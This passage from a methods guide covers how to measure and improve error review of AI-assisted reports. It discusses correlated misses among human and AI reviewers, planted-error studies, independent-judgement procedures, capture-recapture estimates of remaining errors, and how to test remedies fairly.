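| More search time (S = 0.80) | 0.64 | 7.1 | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Source passages beside claims (S = 0.80) | 0.64 | 7.1 | 0 | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| Training that improves sensitivity (D = 0.95) | 0.62 | 5.8 | 1.5 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Instruction to report anything doubtful (D = 0.95) | 0.62 | 5.8 | 0 | 9.3 | −3.5 |

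The training row is based on ten hours of practice spread over 400 reports, and the source-passage row excludes the work of building the display. Extra search time only breaks even here, but it would save about seven minutes per report if each error wasted twice as much time. The instruction in the last row changes the criterion but not sensitivity, so F rises from 0.20 to 0.48 and the extra false alarms waste more time than the extra hits save.

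A team can choose what to try first as follows:

1. Rule out access and response failures, which neither training nor extra time will fix.
2. Estimate search and decision failures per 100 errors, with their intervals, for the kinds of error that do the most harm.
3. Look for the cause of the larger group. Reviewers may never open the source, for example, or may open it and not know which number to divide by.
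4. Estimate the net saving from each remedy that addresses that cause.
5. Try the best one on part of the team. If the intervals are too wide to show which stage is weaker, start with whatever is cheapest to undo.

### What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer can catch errors that the first never reached or misjudged, but only if the two miss different errors. If each misses 48 percent of errors and all their failures are independent, both will miss about 23 percent (0.48²), so together they report 77 percent.

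Now suppose they search independently but share the same misjudgements, perhaps because the same person trained them. Twenty percent of the errors look correct to both. They miss the other 80 percent only when neither reaches the error, so their combined hit rate is:

0.80 × (1 − 0.35²) = 0.70

The table extends this to larger teams and adds a case in which everyone skips the same parts.

| Reviewers | All failures independent | Same misjudgements, independent searches | Same parts skipped, independent judgements |
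|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

When reviewers share the same misjudgements, no number of them can get past 80 percent. If everyone on a team calculates growth the way Tom does, the fifth person to read page nine will approve the wrong percentage for the same reason the first did. Training the team to calculate growth correctly would help more than adding another reader.

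Giving one random searcher twice as long also cuts the chance of not reaching an error from 0.35 to 0.35², so that person would report 70 percent of errors too. On this model, a second person's fresh judgement accounts for the rise from 70 to 77 percent.

A second reviewer also raises false alarms. Using the times above, and assuming the two reviewers' failures are fully independent, the extra hits save 14.7 minutes per report, but the second search takes 10.5 minutes and the extra false alarms take 5.7. The net loss is 1.5 minutes per report, so a second reviewer makes more sense for reports in which an error would be unusually damaging. Acting only on errors that both reviewers report would reduce false alarms, but it would cut the hit rate to 27 percent.

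### How much reviewers overlap

Human reviewers often flag different errors in the same output. In *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists checked each report without being told whether a radiologist or an AI system had written it. Of the 671 errors, 553 (82 percent) were flagged by only one of the three. For errors in AI-written reports, the share was 80 percent.

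If every flag were a real error and the radiologists worked independently, each would have caught only about one error in five. But some flags were probably differences of opinion. When the three most senior radiologists reread the cases flagged for a critical error, the share of AI-written reports with such an error fell from 4.7 to 3.1 percent. A team that counts every flag as a real error will therefore overestimate what extra reviewers add.

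Planted errors avoid that problem. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran eleven AI review systems on them between March and June 2026. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

All eleven systems missed the same seven errors. If they had missed errors independently, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500. All seven were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, but to get the benefit of pooling, someone would have to read the 3,641 comments the eleven systems made, including duplicates, compared with 512 from the best system alone.

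Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in astrophysics papers and also found that different AI reviewers caught only partly overlapping sets of errors. The correlations between these sets ranged from 0.2 to 0.54.

AI judges overlap much more when they all assess the same item. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models, now well behind the best, whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is:

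effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their mistakes. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Using models from different companies helped little, because their mistakes were almost as correlated as those of models from the same company. Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth about twice as many votes, though some of these items are ambiguous even to people.

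*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar pattern in grading. Three AI judges repeated another model's confident mistakes in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121.

Kohli's task resembles a cued test because the judges didn't have to find the item, whereas the reviewers in the planted-error experiments had to search whole papers. Together, the results look like the case in which reviewers search differently but misjudge the same things. That reading is tentative because the models and tasks differ and some evidence doesn't fit. For example, in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), AI models named similar limitations when they assessed cancer research papers, while human experts named different, complementary ones.

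People who use the same AI tools may also become less independent of each other. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) compared the problems raised by two reviewers of the same paper and measured the share of the shorter list that also appeared in the other. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, this overlap rose from 12.0 percent for the 2026 conference to 21.3 percent for 2027, and the average number of new problems added by a third review fell from 6.12 to 5.46. Overlap was 4.5 percentage points higher between two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited than between two unflagged reviews of the same paper.

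Overlap also rose between unflagged reviews, from 10.8 to 14.5 percent, so visible AI use doesn't explain the whole change. Gusev didn't check whether the criticisms were correct, and reviewers who get better at finding real problems will also agree more often. Even so, a second reviewer who starts from the same AI-written list of concerns as the first is likely to add less.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

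*Beyond AI advice* compares ordinary AI advice with a procedure that keeps judgements independent. A person and an AI system each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the answer stands. Otherwise, a second person decides. The researchers simulated this by recombining judgements from ten existing datasets on tasks including skin cancer diagnosis and fake video detection. The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice, and it needed the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

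The gain came from cases in which the AI was right. When the first person disagreed with a correct AI answer, the second person sided with the AI 71 percent of the time, while people who received the correct answer as advice switched to it 34 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer 47 percent of the time, while people receiving advice kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time. Cases that mislead an AI evidently often mislead people too.

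The AI was right in 77 percent of cases, so the procedure had a net benefit. The result could be worse in error review, which aims to catch the cases where an AI was wrong. If the checking system shares the drafting system's mistakes and the first reviewer accepts them too, the second person never sees the case. Teams should therefore test the procedure on planted errors before using it to replace a full second review.

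### Estimating the errors nobody found

Overlap can also help estimate how many errors remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and counting the marked animals in a second catch. Software engineers have adapted this method, called capture-recapture, to inspections.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 real errors in a batch of reports, another finds 10, and six of the errors are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, so presumably found half of all the errors. The total is then 20. The two have found 16 different errors, which leaves about four. In general:

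estimated total = n₁ × n₂/m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of errors each reviewer found, and m is the number both found. Briand, El Emam and colleagues explain in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* that the formula assumes all errors are equally easy to find. Errors that are hard for everyone to find break this assumption. The next table applies the formula to two reviewers from the worked example and 100 errors.

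| | All failures independent | Same misjudgements |
|---|---|---|
| Errors each reviewer finds | 52 | 52 |
| Errors both find | 27 | 34 |
| Different errors found | 77 | 70 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 80 |
| Estimated remaining | 23 | 10 |
| Actually remaining | 23 | 30 |

The estimate misses all 20 errors that neither reviewer can recognize, because they never appear in the data. The larger overlap makes the review look more thorough when it is less so. The estimate will be too high if one reviewer concentrates on figures and the other on citations, because they will find few of the same errors. Counting false alarms as errors will usually raise it too.

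Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on requirements documents whose defects they already knew, using inspections by software professionals at NASA. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates were often much too low. With four or five, versions that allow some defects to be harder to find than others had a median error of 5 to 16 percent. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also concluded that the method underestimates the number of remaining defects, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*.

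*A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) found theoretical limits to correcting each estimate by scaling it up by the shortfall in earlier inspections, and the data confirmed them. One likely difficulty is that the shortfall depends on how many hard-to-find errors each batch contains. When two reviewers cover the same material and confirm every error, a team should treat the estimate as a rough minimum.

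The formula fails when the reviewers have no errors in common, because it then divides by zero. A corrected version adds one to each count:

estimated total = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

*Context Engineering* (2026) applies this formula to AI-assisted work in which one review found no problems and another found 12. The formula gives an estimated total of 12, which implies that no problems remain. This is no evidence that the work is clean, because the formula always gives the other reviewer's count when one reviewer finds nothing.

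### Testing the remedy

Reviewers often improve with practice or because they know they are being tested, so a higher hit rate after a remedy is introduced doesn't prove that the remedy worked. A team should randomly assign some reviewers to get the remedy and others to carry on as before, then compare the two groups' hit rates on new planted errors.

The groups should also review the same mix of outputs. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) considers a system that sends a share b of answers to review, including a share R of the faulty ones. If the overall error rate is q, the error rate among the answers released without review is:

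q × (1 − R)/(1 − b)

For a fixed b, the same rise in R removes five times as many errors when q is 10 percent as when it is 2 percent. A remedy could therefore look better just because the group that received it had worse drafts.

The comparison group should get the best low-effort alternative, not just the old process. Zubeldia and colleagues built a reviewing system from several AI agents that caught 70.6 percent of the errors planted in astrophysics papers. The best single model caught 61.3 percent with long instructions but 68.9 percent with a shorter prompt, which removed most of the new system's lead. If a remedy adds ten minutes to each review, a fair comparison group would get ten more minutes without the remedy.

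False alarms must be measured separately, on clean outputs. Zubeldia and colleagues included an unaltered copy of every paper. The shorter prompt raised detection by 8 to 16 points over a one-sentence request for a review, but 17 to 27 percent of its flags on clean astrophysics papers were false, compared with 1 to 9 percent for the one-sentence request. These are shares of all flags, so they aren't values of F. The study also reported the time and cost of each system. The multi-agent system took about 24 minutes per paper, and a single model took one or two minutes.

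To learn why a remedy worked, the team must repeat both the ordinary review and the cued test. Suppose the team puts source passages beside claims, and the hit rate is 63 percent with the passages and 54 percent without. If D is 0.80 in both groups, S rose from about 0.68 to 0.79, as intended. If D is 0.80 without the passages but only 0.72 with them, S rose to about 0.88, but worse judgement offset some of the gain, perhaps because reviewers trusted the displayed passages too readily. Having reviewers open the full source more often might then recover the lost gain.

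Detecting a rise from 52 to 64 percent with reasonable reliability takes about 260 planted errors in each group if every result is independent, but results from the same person are correlated. With ten reviewers per group and the correlation of 0.1 used earlier, no number of planted errors would be enough, because differences between reviewers would hide the effect. Measuring everyone before and after the change, and comparing how much each group improved, removes much of this variation; otherwise the team needs more reviewers.

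Teams need to repeat the test when the drafting model changes, using planted errors based on the new model's mistakes. If they reuse the old errors, they could end up measuring how well reviewers catch mistakes the new model no longer makes. They also need to repeat the test when the checking model changes, but they may not notice the change. Litvak points out that providers update some models without renaming them, and that the commercial review tools he tested showed no version number. A team that relies on such a tool can record the date of each test and rerun a small private set of planted errors and clean outputs every month.
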